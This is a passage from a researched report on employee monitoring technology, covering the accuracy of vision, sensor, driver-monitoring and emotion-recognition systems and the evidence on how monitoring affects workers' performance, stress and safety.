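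Models that handle both images and text could in principle assess a whole scene instead of looking for one object. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two small models of this kind on 355 pairs of images showing a worker and an excavator. The images in each pair differed only in whether the worker stood dangerously close or at a safe distance. One model labeled 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous, and the other labeled all of them that way.

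The models had information about the worker's distance, since Zhou could tell from their internal activity, with fair accuracy, whether the worker was near or far. But the presence of a worker affected the hazard score two to three times as much as the distance did, apparently because the models had learned to associate workers and excavators with danger. A higher-resolution camera wouldn't fix that. When Zhou made one model's answer depend on its own information about distance, the model correctly identified 58% of safe scenes as safe, up from 36%, and caught the same share of real hazards. Larger models may do better, but an employer would need to test them on safe scenes as well as dangerous ones.

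### Movement sensors and new people

Researchers have reported accuracy of up to 99% for software that uses wearable sensors to recognise construction tasks. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026) examined the data behind those claims, which came from 13 people doing 16 tasks in a laboratory. They trained the software on data from 12 people and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until each person had been the test case once. Accuracy averaged 77.5% and ranged from 61.9% to 88.7% depending on the person.

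Much of the gap comes from how researchers divide the data. The software analyses movement in short overlapping stretches, for example seconds 1 to 5 and then seconds 2 to 6. If researchers split these stretches at random between training and testing, the test data contains near-copies of the training data, from the same people. Employers usually buy systems trained on another employer's workers, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

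Accuracy also depends on the equipment. It fell to 53% when the software used only a sensor in the trouser pocket. It rose to 82% when the software used all three sensors and analysed ten seconds of data at a time, but a safety warning that takes that long may come too late. The software often confused walking with climbing, which could matter to an employer that pays extra for work at height.

Accuracy also drops outside the laboratory. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenHAR*, describe how it falls when the people, devices or sensor positions change, and developed a more robust method. They deployed it on 9,985 delivery couriers, and it labelled 2.15 billion activities in a month. If just 1% of those labels were wrong, each courier would have more than 2,000 wrong labels a month. Those errors may not matter when the data is used to map staircases, but they would matter if they affected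 pay. Video systems are also less accurate in unfamiliar settings, even in offices, according to Ghosh, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Improved Human Activity Recognition in Office Space Videos*.

### Drivers who look away for a reason

Driver monitoring systems can misdetect what a driver is doing and also lose the context. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah, 2025) tested three programs on footage from people's own cars. The programs sorted five-second clips into six categories, such as normal driving, personal grooming and a turned head. The best program got 55.3% right. All three nearly always recognised a stopped car, so their accuracy for moving cars was probably lower than their overall accuracy.

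A driver who checks a mirror or watches a pedestrian turns their head much like one who is distracted. Dontoh and colleagues added video of the road to supply the missing context. This improved one program's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points but reduced another's by 7.2, so the extra video helps only if the software can combine the two views sensibly.

The system in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue* caught every glance away from the road in tests with 27 people, but recognised normal driving in only 20 of 27 tests. Since drivers spend most of a shift looking ahead, mistakes about normal driving can easily outnumber correct alerts.

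Tests of fatigue detection give mixed results. In *InCarEmo* (2026), the researchers' own model, trained for the task, reached 84.6% accuracy, while older general-purpose models reached between 38% and 66%. A system already in use may do worse. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* describes a logistics company whose cameras sounded an alarm and uploaded a six-second clip whenever a driver yawned or closed their eyes often. The researchers, who used clips from 4,851 of the company's vehicles, report a high false alarm rate but give no figure.

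### When the count is right and the conclusion is wrong

Better detection can't fix a measure like Amazon's "Time Off Task", because a scanner can time a gap correctly without showing whether the worker wasted it. According to VentureBeat, concerns about such systems led to a California bill, AB 701, that would stop employers from counting against workers' productivity the time they spend following health and safety rules.

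An employer can test whether a measure is valid by comparing it with an outcome the employer cares about. If cashiers who say "thank you" more often don't get fewer complaints or more returning customers, counting the phrase is a poor measure of service. The comparison has to be fair, though, since a cashier on a quiet morning shift may get fewer complaints for reasons unrelated to manners.

Lost context is harder to test for because the reason differs each time. About 86% of the activities that Hong and colleagues' system recorded were "still", and a courier can be still because he is resting, driving a van or waiting for a lift. A camera could also correctly report that two workers stood too close together when their jobs left them no room to stand further apart. Os Keyes, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that many meatpacking plants and warehouses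 aren't designed to let people keep their distance.

### Can software tell what a worker feels?

Emotion recognition systems must also infer a feeling from the movement they detect. A camera may correctly detect that a cashier has lowered her eyebrows, but she might be angry, concentrating or squinting at the sun. Scientists therefore mostly dispute whether facial movements are a valid measure of emotion, and less whether software can detect them.

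In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of emotion, contrary to the common assumption that people can readily infer an emotion from a face. Some companies were then experimenting with software that tracked job applicants' faces. The reviewers argued that such software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

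Later research supports much of this criticism. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Actors pose emotions and may not feel them, so the study can't show how people's faces move at work. But actors are the group one would most expect to use standard expressions.

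Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say that scientists still debate how people express emotion. They say that people do so through changing movements of the whole body, in a particular context. That counts against software that classifies a single image of a face, but it doesn't settle whether a system with more information could do better.

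Some defenders argue that these systems should be compared with human judgement, which is also poor. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) notes that even trained professionals struggle to read faces and that many useful cues are too brief for people to notice. It concludes that software recognises honest self-promotion and deception much better than interviewers do. The argument is a serious one because nobody measures how often a manager misreads people. But an interview is a much narrower setting than a working day, and a tool can be more accurate than people and still be wrong too often to justify rejecting or firing someone.

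Others point out that surveys depend on memory and wearable sensors need charging, while cameras can record faces for years without any effort from workers. *WELD* (2025) describes a project that did this in one organisation using its existing security cameras. The method is convenient, but even years of recorded expressions do not establish what workers felt.

Developers have also built better models. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) introduced a test with 40 categories of emotion and models that achieved leading results on it. Its developers acknowledge that human judgements vary substantially and that facial expressions alone have inherent limits. The test uses synthetic faces labelled by experts, so a high score shows that the software agrees with experts about how a face looks, but neither judgement can be checked against what a real person felt.

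On this evidence, employers can reasonably use software to describe expressions but not to establish what a particular worker feels. EU law now bans most emotion recognition at work. Monitoring fatigue is easier to defend because fatigue has physical signs, such as slow eyelid movements, though the results for drivers show that it is still difficult to detect.

### Who gets more of the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between workers. In Ul Haq and colleagues' tests, the software was wrong more than three times as often for the person it recognised worst as for the person it recognised best. Only three of the 13 participants were women, and all 13 were healthy adults, so the results can't show how well the software would recognise someone with a limp, a tremor or a prosthetic limb. It could easily be wrong more often about such a worker, who moves differently from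 everyone in the training data.

There is also good reason to worry that the systems make more errors about workers with darker skin. Some photographic technology favours lighter skin, and VentureBeat describes several resulting failures outside the workplace. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, showed that a Google image recognition service had labelled a thermometer as a gun when a Black person held it and as an electronic device when a light-skinned person did. A security system from ST Technologies misidentified Black children more often than others. The problem is therefore real, but these cases don't show how often safety cameras make such errors about workers.

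Sandeep Pandya of Everguard, the steelworks safety company, replied that its training data came from diverse groups of workers and that uniforms and protective equipment make industrial workers look alike to the software. This is plausible for a program that looks for helmets, but much less reassuring for a camera that has to find a driver's eyelids.

Accent can have the same effect on software that scores speech. Suppose two cashiers each thank 100 customers. The software recognises the thanks 98 times for one and 88 times for the other, who has a regional accent. If managers speak to everyone who scores below 90, they will speak to the second cashier even though both behaved identically. Collecting more data won't correct the scores, because the software makes the same mistake every week.

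Employers can reduce some of these differences by adjusting the software to individuals. When Ul Haq and colleagues added 30% of each person's own data to the training set, average accuracy for the four people with the worst results rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. To do the same, an employer would have to measure each worker's error rate, then collect more data from the workers with the highest rates.

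## Does monitoring raise output, and what does it cost in stress and satisfaction?

Two reviews that combine decades of studies suggest that, on average, monitoring doesn't improve performance and slightly increases stress. But the effects vary widely between workplaces. Software that caught waiters stealing raised restaurants' sales by about 7%. Closer monitoring at a Chinese car maker raised output but also made new workers more likely to quit.

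### Why employers expect monitoring to work

The usual argument for monitoring comes from agency theory, an economic account of what happens when one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job. No contract can specify every detail of the work, so the worker has some freedom over how to do it and how hard to try. The theory assumes that workers are self-interested and will do as little as they can without endangering their pay. The employer can't easily respond, because effort is hard to see and the worker knows more about it. Monitoring lets the employer see who is loafing and react, and workers who expect a reaction should work harder.

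The predicted effect on output depends on what the employer measures. Most jobs involve several tasks, and if the employer measures only one, workers have a reason to neglect the others. A call centre that times calls but doesn't check whether they solved the customer's problem may get shorter calls and more customers ringing back. Monitoring may also signal distrust and make people less willing to work hard, which would cancel out some of the gain.

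### What the combined studies found

In the meta-analysis *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 233 results from 70 separate groups of people. Before they began, they publicly registered the prediction that monitoring would be linked to better performance, but they found no such link.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
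|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The studies found slightly more counterproductive work behaviour under monitoring, although agency theory predicts less. The term means voluntary acts that harm the employer or colleagues, such as theft or deliberate slowness.

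A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the differences between people (the variance) that is associated with the other factor. Since 0.10 squared is 0.01, monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in workers' job satisfaction, and other factors, such as pay, managers and temperament, account for the rest. For stress, the correlation of 0.11 means that if an employer monitored 100 of its 200 workers, about 54 of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with about 46 of the others.

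Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects can do serious harm because people may be monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.11 doesn't show that the harm builds up. People might instead get used to monitoring.

In the second, larger meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. Like the first meta-analysis, theirs found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and linked monitoring to more stress.

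In an earlier version of the same project, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance of a job's main tasks. The larger published analysis doesn't support that gain, so it isn't a reliable guide for employers. The 2020 version also found correlations of 0.19 with stress and 0.34 with a feeling of invaded privacy, though the privacy figure came from only four samples. It found no clear link with job satisfaction (−0.02), fairness (−0.04) or commitment to the employer (−0.10). The evidence that monitoring raises stress is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it lowers satisfaction.

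### How an average of zero can hide gains and losses

Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring helps performance in some workplaces and harms it in others, which would explain an average correlation near zero. They estimated that the true correlation varies between studies, apart from chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between −0.11 and 0.09. Monitoring would then go with better performance in slightly under half of settings and worse performance in the rest.

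For stress, the average is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.18. By the same calculation, monitoring would go with more stress in nearly three-quarters of settings and less in the rest, which is a more lopsided result.

Both research teams looked for features of the monitoring or the study that could explain these differences. Siegel and colleagues compared monitoring with and without performance targets, with and without feedback to the worker, and in laboratories and real workplaces:

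| Type of study | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Without targets | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| With feedback | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Without feedback | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| In a real workplace | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| In a laboratory | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

None of the performance figures differs clearly from zero. Targets seem to make monitored workers less satisfied, but that finding comes from two samples totaling about 120 people.

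The feedback result is surprising because managers usually think feedback helps. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers may learn little from a screen showing how much they have already done. The apparent effect of feedback may also partly reflect the difference between short experiments and real jobs, since all 11 stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces.

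That difference affects the main stress result too. In a laboratory, researchers usually decide who is monitored, so any difference in stress probably comes from the monitoring. Most of the workplace studies instead compared workers who were already monitored with workers who weren't, or asked workers how much they were monitored. Simple, repetitive work is easiest to monitor and may be stressful anyway, so some of the 0.16 found in workplaces may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring. But laboratory experiments may miss real stress, because students who will never see the researcher again have little to fear from a bad score.

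Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version also compared more and less invasive monitoring. They counted monitoring as more invasive if it recorded more kinds of behaviour, singled out individuals or gave workers less control over it. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes to work (−0.17), a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22) and worse performance (−0.22). The performance figure comes from only six samples, and the true value could be close to zero. Still, it doesn't support the idea that adding a second or third kind of monitoring will get more work done.

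Workers reacted better when employers were open about the monitoring. Transparency had a correlation of 0.38 with job satisfaction and 0.22 with a sense of fairness. Its correlation with performance was 0.10, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Workers' control over the monitoring had a similar correlation with their sense of fairness, at 0.26.

The evidence is contradictory on whether the employer's purpose for monitoring is linked to performance. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version, monitoring without a stated purpose had no clear link with task performance (−0.05), while monitoring for safety or administration was linked to better performance (0.20). Siegel and colleagues found slightly better results when no purpose was stated than when the purpose was to maintain performance (0.03 versus −0.04), but the difference was too small to interpret. Neither analysis could test the plausible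 idea that developmental monitoring, which gives workers feedback for learning, causes less stress than evaluative monitoring, because almost no one had measured this.

### Waiters who stole less and sold more

Some of the best evidence for agency theory comes from American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for theft by waiters. In the most common trick, a customer pays cash for a drink and leaves. The waiter keeps the cash and moves the drink to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing, so that table's payment covers it. The program sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible. Its designers made it flag only blatant cases, to avoid false accusations.

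The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on when the supplier's installers could reach them, not on how much their staff stole. So the researchers could compare the change in restaurants that had just installed the software with the change over the same weeks in restaurants still waiting for it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between restaurants and anything that affected all of them at once, such as a holiday. As a check, the researchers assigned installation dates to restaurants at random 60 times. The false dates produced much smaller effects than the real ones.

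After the restaurants installed monitoring, flagged theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Drink sales, which bring in about half of these restaurants' profits, rose by 10.5%. Tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the bill. The drop in theft grew over the first three months, so it wasn't just a brief reaction to something new.

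The rise in revenue was more than 100 times the fall in flagged theft. Pierce and colleagues' main explanation is that waiters can make extra income either by stealing or by selling more and earning bigger tips, so selling became the better option once stealing became riskier. Waiters may also have been stealing far more than the software could prove, in which case some of the "new" revenue may have been money they used to pocket. The higher tips suggest that service did improve, but the increase in tips was too small to settle how much of the revenue came from extra effort.

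Managers rarely fired the thieves, partly because new waiters are expensive to train and there were too many thieves to replace. Waiters with a record of theft left more often, apparently by choice, and other waiters got about two extra hours of work a week. But individual waiters sold about $2 more per hour after the software arrived than before, so replacing dishonest staff can't explain most of the gain. The published version of *Cleaning House* reaches the same conclusion.

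Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring goes with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, which seems to conflict with these results, but the studies measured different things. Restaurant Guard searched sales records for six kinds of theft. The studies Siegel and colleagues pooled relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and covered behaviour as varied as browsing the internet and breaking company rules. A waiter who stops stealing might start arriving late out of resentment, which the theft reports wouldn't show. Employers may also be more likely to install monitoring where staff already misbehave, which would produce a positive correlation even if the monitoring worked.

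### Pilots, car workers and call centres

Airline captains are a useful comparison with waiters because they are highly skilled and don't live on tips. In *The impact of management practices on employee productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) ran a field experiment on monitoring captains' performance, giving them feedback, setting them targets and offering prosocial incentives, which reward good performance by benefiting others. According to Siegel and colleagues, captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific limit to meet. So targets can improve performance in some jobs, even though the pooled studies found no general benefit.

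Monitoring may have worked for waiters and captains because their employers measured something close to what they wanted, since stolen money and burned fuel are both direct costs, and because the workers could improve the results. Waiters who stopped stealing could make up the lost income through honest work, and captains had a definite target to aim for. A warehouse worker whose idle time depends on when parcels arrive has much less control over the measurement.

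Many older experiments measured performance on tasks unlike ordinary work. Siegel and colleagues mention one in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and another in which they folded paper aeroplanes. In most, performance didn't affect anyone's pay. Agency theory predicts little about what people will do when nothing depends on the result, so these experiments test it only weakly. But the lack of incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the average effect Siegel and colleagues found in real workplaces isn't clearly above zero, even though they included Gosnell and colleagues' experiment.

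Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of electronic hand-washing monitors in hospitals, because washing hands is one well-defined act and most jobs have many parts. Their average may therefore be little help in judging whether monitoring can improve a single simple habit.

Research in call centres gives some support for frequent monitoring. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality was better when less time passed between electronic assessments. The study covered real employees doing their normal work, but the relationship it found is not necessarily causal. Well-run call centres might both assess their staff often and train them well, and the training could explain the better calls.

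*Money or Monitoring* (2025), a more recent experiment, randomly varied signing bonuses and the intensity of monitoring for new hires at a car manufacturer in China. Both raised output. Bonuses led people to work longer hours, while closer monitoring improved the ratings their managers gave them. But workers who were monitored more closely were also more likely to quit, whereas bonuses made quitting less likely. Because the treatments were assigned at random, this is good evidence that monitoring caused the extra resignations, which a study that measured only output would have missed. Whether the extra output is worth those resignations depends on how long it takes to train a replacement.

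### When explaining or removing the monitoring helps

Some of the difference between workplaces may come from how employers introduce monitoring. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, hired people through an online labour market and sorted them into more and less productive groups. They then randomly decided whom to put under digital surveillance and whether to justify that decision by the person's earlier productivity. Surveillance did not significantly change average performance, but workers produced significantly less when they were monitored without an explanation.

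The same was true when the researchers removed surveillance without an explanation. An employer that quietly switches off an unpopular system therefore can't count on gratitude. The result also adds to the meta-analyses, which found that openness improves attitudes but couldn't show that it affects output. Online workers usually work only briefly for whoever hires them, so explanations might matter more or less in a permanent job.

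Sometimes less control is better. In a randomised trial reported in *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025), a company removed checklists, a traditional form of control rather than AI, from some of its stores. Only stores where regional managers had predicted that removal would work benefited. The benefits coincided with greater trust and commitment, and didn't seem to result from the time workers saved by not filling in forms.

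The company then dropped one checklist in all its stores because workers found it demeaning, but kept another that helped them coordinate production. Asking only whether monitoring works would miss the difference between the two. The regional managers evidently understood that difference, and an employer could ask its own managers to predict a system's effects before buying or removing it.

### Old evidence and new technology

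Most of this research is about older and simpler technology. Half the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. They last searched for studies in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so their analysis can't show how people respond when a modern language model scores their conversations. Most of the studies took place in laboratories or call centres, many with students or clerical workers. The meta-analyses are therefore reliable evidence about counting keystrokes and listening to calls, but only indirect evidence about using a camera to rate a warehouse worker's movements.

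Employers are still buying monitoring technology. Scientific American puts the global market at more than $4 billion in 2026, with major North American companies accounting for much of it.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told them whether an AI or a human would evaluate it. People produced more when they expected an AI evaluator, but for a given amount of work, the quality was lower, whether humans or a language model graded it. An employer who tracked only volume would miss this lower quality. The result is consistent with the warning that workers may put effort into what they think the evaluator rewards.

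People with an AI evaluator were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, but this didn't appear to explain the differences in quantity or quality. The experiment compared AI evaluation with human evaluation, so it can't show whether either is better than no evaluation. It was also too short to show whether people would change their behaviour again after weeks of feedback.

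Evidence on AI's health effects comes mostly from surveys on algorithmic management. In *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026), workers who perceived more algorithmic management had worse physical and mental health. *Algorithmic management and employees' work withdrawal behavior* (2026) linked algorithmic management to anxiety about AI and to withdrawal from work. The link with anxiety was weaker among workers who found the system transparent, much as in the older research.

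The withdrawal study questioned one group of people at a single point in time, and it warns against reading the results as cause and effect. An anxious worker may notice the software more, or an employer may use more software in jobs that people already dislike. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (2026) describes the evidence as "fragmented and methodologically constrained", although most of it links algorithmic management to a faster pace of work, less autonomy and poorer well-being. The 2026 study uses a representative random sample to test whether the pattern holds across different kinds of work.

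Researchers have also lacked a standard way to measure how much monitoring a worker experiences. Siegel and colleagues found that many studies had made up their own questions, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Algorithmic management*, Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues (2025) developed an 11-item questionnaire to measure how far software has taken over steps in a person's work, and tested it on 1,005 workers in Germany. If other researchers adopt it, they could tell whether two studies found different effects or measured different things.

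The best new evidence on job satisfaction comes from a survey about hypothetical workplaces. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge workplaces that differed only in their safety systems. They expected less satisfaction and less meaningful work under AI monitoring than under human supervisors, and adding a human to the AI system didn't help. This design avoids the bias that arises in real workplaces because employers choose which jobs to monitor. But people are often poor at predicting how they will feel, and after a year of working with such a system they may mind it less, or much more.

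## Does monitoring make work safer?

Monitoring can get people to wash their hands more often, drive more carefully and keep to legal working hours. There is much less evidence that it prevents infections, crashes or injuries. When the United States made electronic logs compulsory in trucks, drivers broke the limits on working hours less often, but small firms had no fewer crashes. In warehouses, where employers use monitoring to keep up the pace of work, it may even cause injuries.

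Workers and lawmakers accept safety more readily than other reasons for monitoring. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety. But to make work safer, a monitoring system has to change what people do, and that change has to prevent harm. Most studies measure only the change in behaviour, because serious accidents are so rare that a single workplace may have too few to show a difference.

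### Hand washing in hospitals

Hand washing is a good test of whether monitoring can improve a single safety habit. Hospital staff often clean their hands less than half the times they should, which can spread infections between patients. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser.

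The data covered 42 hospitals, three and a half years and more than 20 million hand-washing opportunities. Because the units started monitoring at different times, Staats and colleagues could separate the effect of the badges from general trends, much as Pierce and colleagues did with the restaurants' theft-monitoring software.

Hospital staff washed their hands much more often once badges began monitoring them. Compliance averaged about 55% while the badges were in use, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that the improvement peaked in the twentieth month, and that after three years dispenser use had fallen back to its first-month level, which was still higher than before the badges. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the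 whole gain. Units that already had better compliance benefited more.

Nine hospital units later stopped using badges to monitor individuals. The dispensers still counted how often people used them, and hand washing fell below where it had been before the badges were introduced. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that fear of penalties may have replaced caregivers' own motivation, according to *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* in Becker's Hospital Review. She said the data couldn't test this. The nine units also weren't chosen at random, and a hospital that stops monitoring may be neglecting hand hygiene in other ways, which could also explain the drop.

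A smaller study also found that the benefit didn't last. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers* followed 19 doctors and 53 nurses in a surgical department after they stopped receiving feedback from electronic monitoring. They soon returned to their old routines, even though the follow-up included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Relationship between Hand Hygiene and MDRO Acquisition* (Asrani, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) did not show that better hand washing led to fewer infections in 59 units at four American hospitals that had introduced electronic monitoring. Compliance rose from 41% to 57% in under two years. Yet units in the months with the best hand washing had about the same rate of new cases of the tracked bacteria as units in the months with the worst. The estimated difference was a 5% increase (95% confidence interval: 14% decrease to 28% increase), so the study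 could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also note that units with poor hand washing may get extra help with other kinds of infection control, which would hide the effect.

*Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients* (Genovesi, 2026) reports a much better result, an average 47% fall in infections at 25 hospitals using badges made by BioVigil, Genovesi's employer. These badges remind staff on the spot when they forget to clean their hands, so they may work better than badges that only keep a record.

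But Genovesi had no control group and compared 2024 with a single earlier year at each hospital. The average also gives a 25-bed hospital the same weight as a 750-bed one. At one 25-bed hospital, a 50% rise in infections was only two extra cases, and the falls of 100% at three others may also reflect only a few cases.

### Cab cameras and coaching

The evidence for cameras inside trucks is stronger, at least for how people drive. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) studied 315 vehicles at 20 sites in the United States. Some drivers delivered goods to convenience stores, and others serviced oil and gas operations.

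Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. The system saved 30 seconds of video when it detected a sudden movement, such as hard braking. The researchers analysed one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day, almost 60,000 in all. The vendor's staff checked the clips for about 60 kinds of risky behaviour, including texting and running stop signs, and graded each clip for severity.

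Drivers in the control group had the same cameras but received no individual feedback. The other drivers went through two periods. In one, a light in the cab flashed after a harsh manoeuvre. In the other, supervisors also watched clips with them in private and coached them on safer driving. Some sites started with the lights alone and others started with the coaching. The table shows how often the clips contained serious risky driving. Its "lights only" figure comes from the sites that had not yet had coaching.

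| Period | Drivers given feedback | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

In the study's statistical model, the odds of serious risky driving were 48% lower with coaching than in the control group, relative to each group's starting level. The raw percentages imply a smaller difference of about 28%. Lights alone had no clear effect. They responded only to the vehicle's movements, so they couldn't warn a driver who was texting while driving smoothly.

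The cameras filmed everyone, so the study shows the effect of feedback and coaching, not of installing a camera. An employer that buys cameras but doesn't give supervisors time to talk to drivers shouldn't expect the same result. Even in the study, supervisors logged a coaching session with only 88% of the drivers who had triggered a serious clip.

Drivers didn't return to their old habits when the coaching stopped, unlike the caregivers who lost their badges. But the cameras kept running, so drivers may still have felt watched. The improvement in seat belt use was less durable. Drivers were unbelted in 21% of clips at the start and 14% during coaching, but after the feedback ended they no longer clearly differed from the control group.

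Bell and colleagues couldn't include crashes because the vendor, worried about liability, didn't grade collisions. According to their employer, NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, it is an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often.

A study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has the same limitation. It tracked 354 drivers over 3.8 million miles, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the rate of severe safety events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another during monitoring and coaching. Coaching worked better when it happened within a week of the event, according to Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems*.

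Samsara, which sells cameras and tracking software, says crash rates fell by 73% over 30 months in fleets that used its full system of cameras, alerts and coaching, according to FreightWaves' *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report*. But Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that crash rates also fell by 37% across all of Samsara's larger customers. Fleets that buy the full system may also spend more on training or newer trucks, so the cameras may not explain the difference.

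Better crash data may become available. In June 2026 the trucking industry's research institute, ATRI, asked firms for records from the year before they installed driver-facing cameras and the year after. ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) covers miles driven, crashes that killed or injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, other safety technology the firm added, and whether it uses the footage for coaching or discipline. The details about other technology could help separate the effect of the cameras from that of, say, automatic braking. However, participation is voluntary, and firms that are pleased with their cameras may be more likely to take part.

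### Truck logs cut long hours but not crashes

Electronic logs show why it's risky to judge a safety system only by the behaviour it records. Since December 2017 the US government has required nearly all large trucks to carry a device that logs the driver's working hours. The logs are harder to falsify than paper ones, and the Department of Transportation expected them to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

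Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small trucking firms, many of which waited for the deadline, with a control group of eight large firms that the new rule barely affected because they had installed the devices years earlier.

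Drivers did follow the hours rules more closely. Violations fell by 43% at firms with a single truck, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. The researchers' own article in MH&L, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly.

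Over the same period, though, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at single-truck firms. Crashes at small firms didn't fall, and at those with two to 20 trucks they rose by 9%, Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

The researchers think drivers sped up to protect their income. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, and the device stopped them from working extra hours but didn't record their speed. They also cite research that links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. If the researchers are right, the logs may have replaced the danger of fatigue with the greater danger of faster driving.

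The evidence doesn't fully establish this. Small and very large firms differ in many ways, and something other than the rule may have affected their crash rates differently in 2018. The data also end less than nine months after the rule began. Balthrop concluded that the logs "did not immediately achieve" fewer accidents, which leaves open whether drivers and firms adapted later.

The rule also made it easier for employers to monitor drivers for other reasons. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the compulsory devices became a "backbone for corporate surveillance", because firms had to buy equipment they could also use for their own purposes. The safety benefit of a compulsory device therefore has to justify this additional monitoring as well as the recording of hours.

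### Helmet cameras and fatigue sensors

There appears to be no independent trial showing that injuries fall when employers use cameras that detect missing helmets or near misses, or wearable devices that warn workers about fatigue or heat. Studies of these systems mostly test how accurately they detect such things, and the driving and helmet tests showed that accuracy varies a lot. Vendors' counts of unsafe acts don't reliably show whether work has become safer either, because a camera could record fewer missing helmets if workers have become more careful or if they have learned where it points.

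A proper trial would need to be large. Suppose a typical site has four serious injuries a year and cameras would reduce that to three. If injuries happen independently, researchers would need more than 50 sites with cameras and as many without, for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a single site, injuries could easily fall from four one year to two the next by chance.

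Employers can still have good reasons to use these systems before such a trial exists, especially alarms that keep someone from stepping in front of a truck. But too many false alarms may teach workers to ignore real ones. Employers can check for this by recording how often workers respond to alarms.

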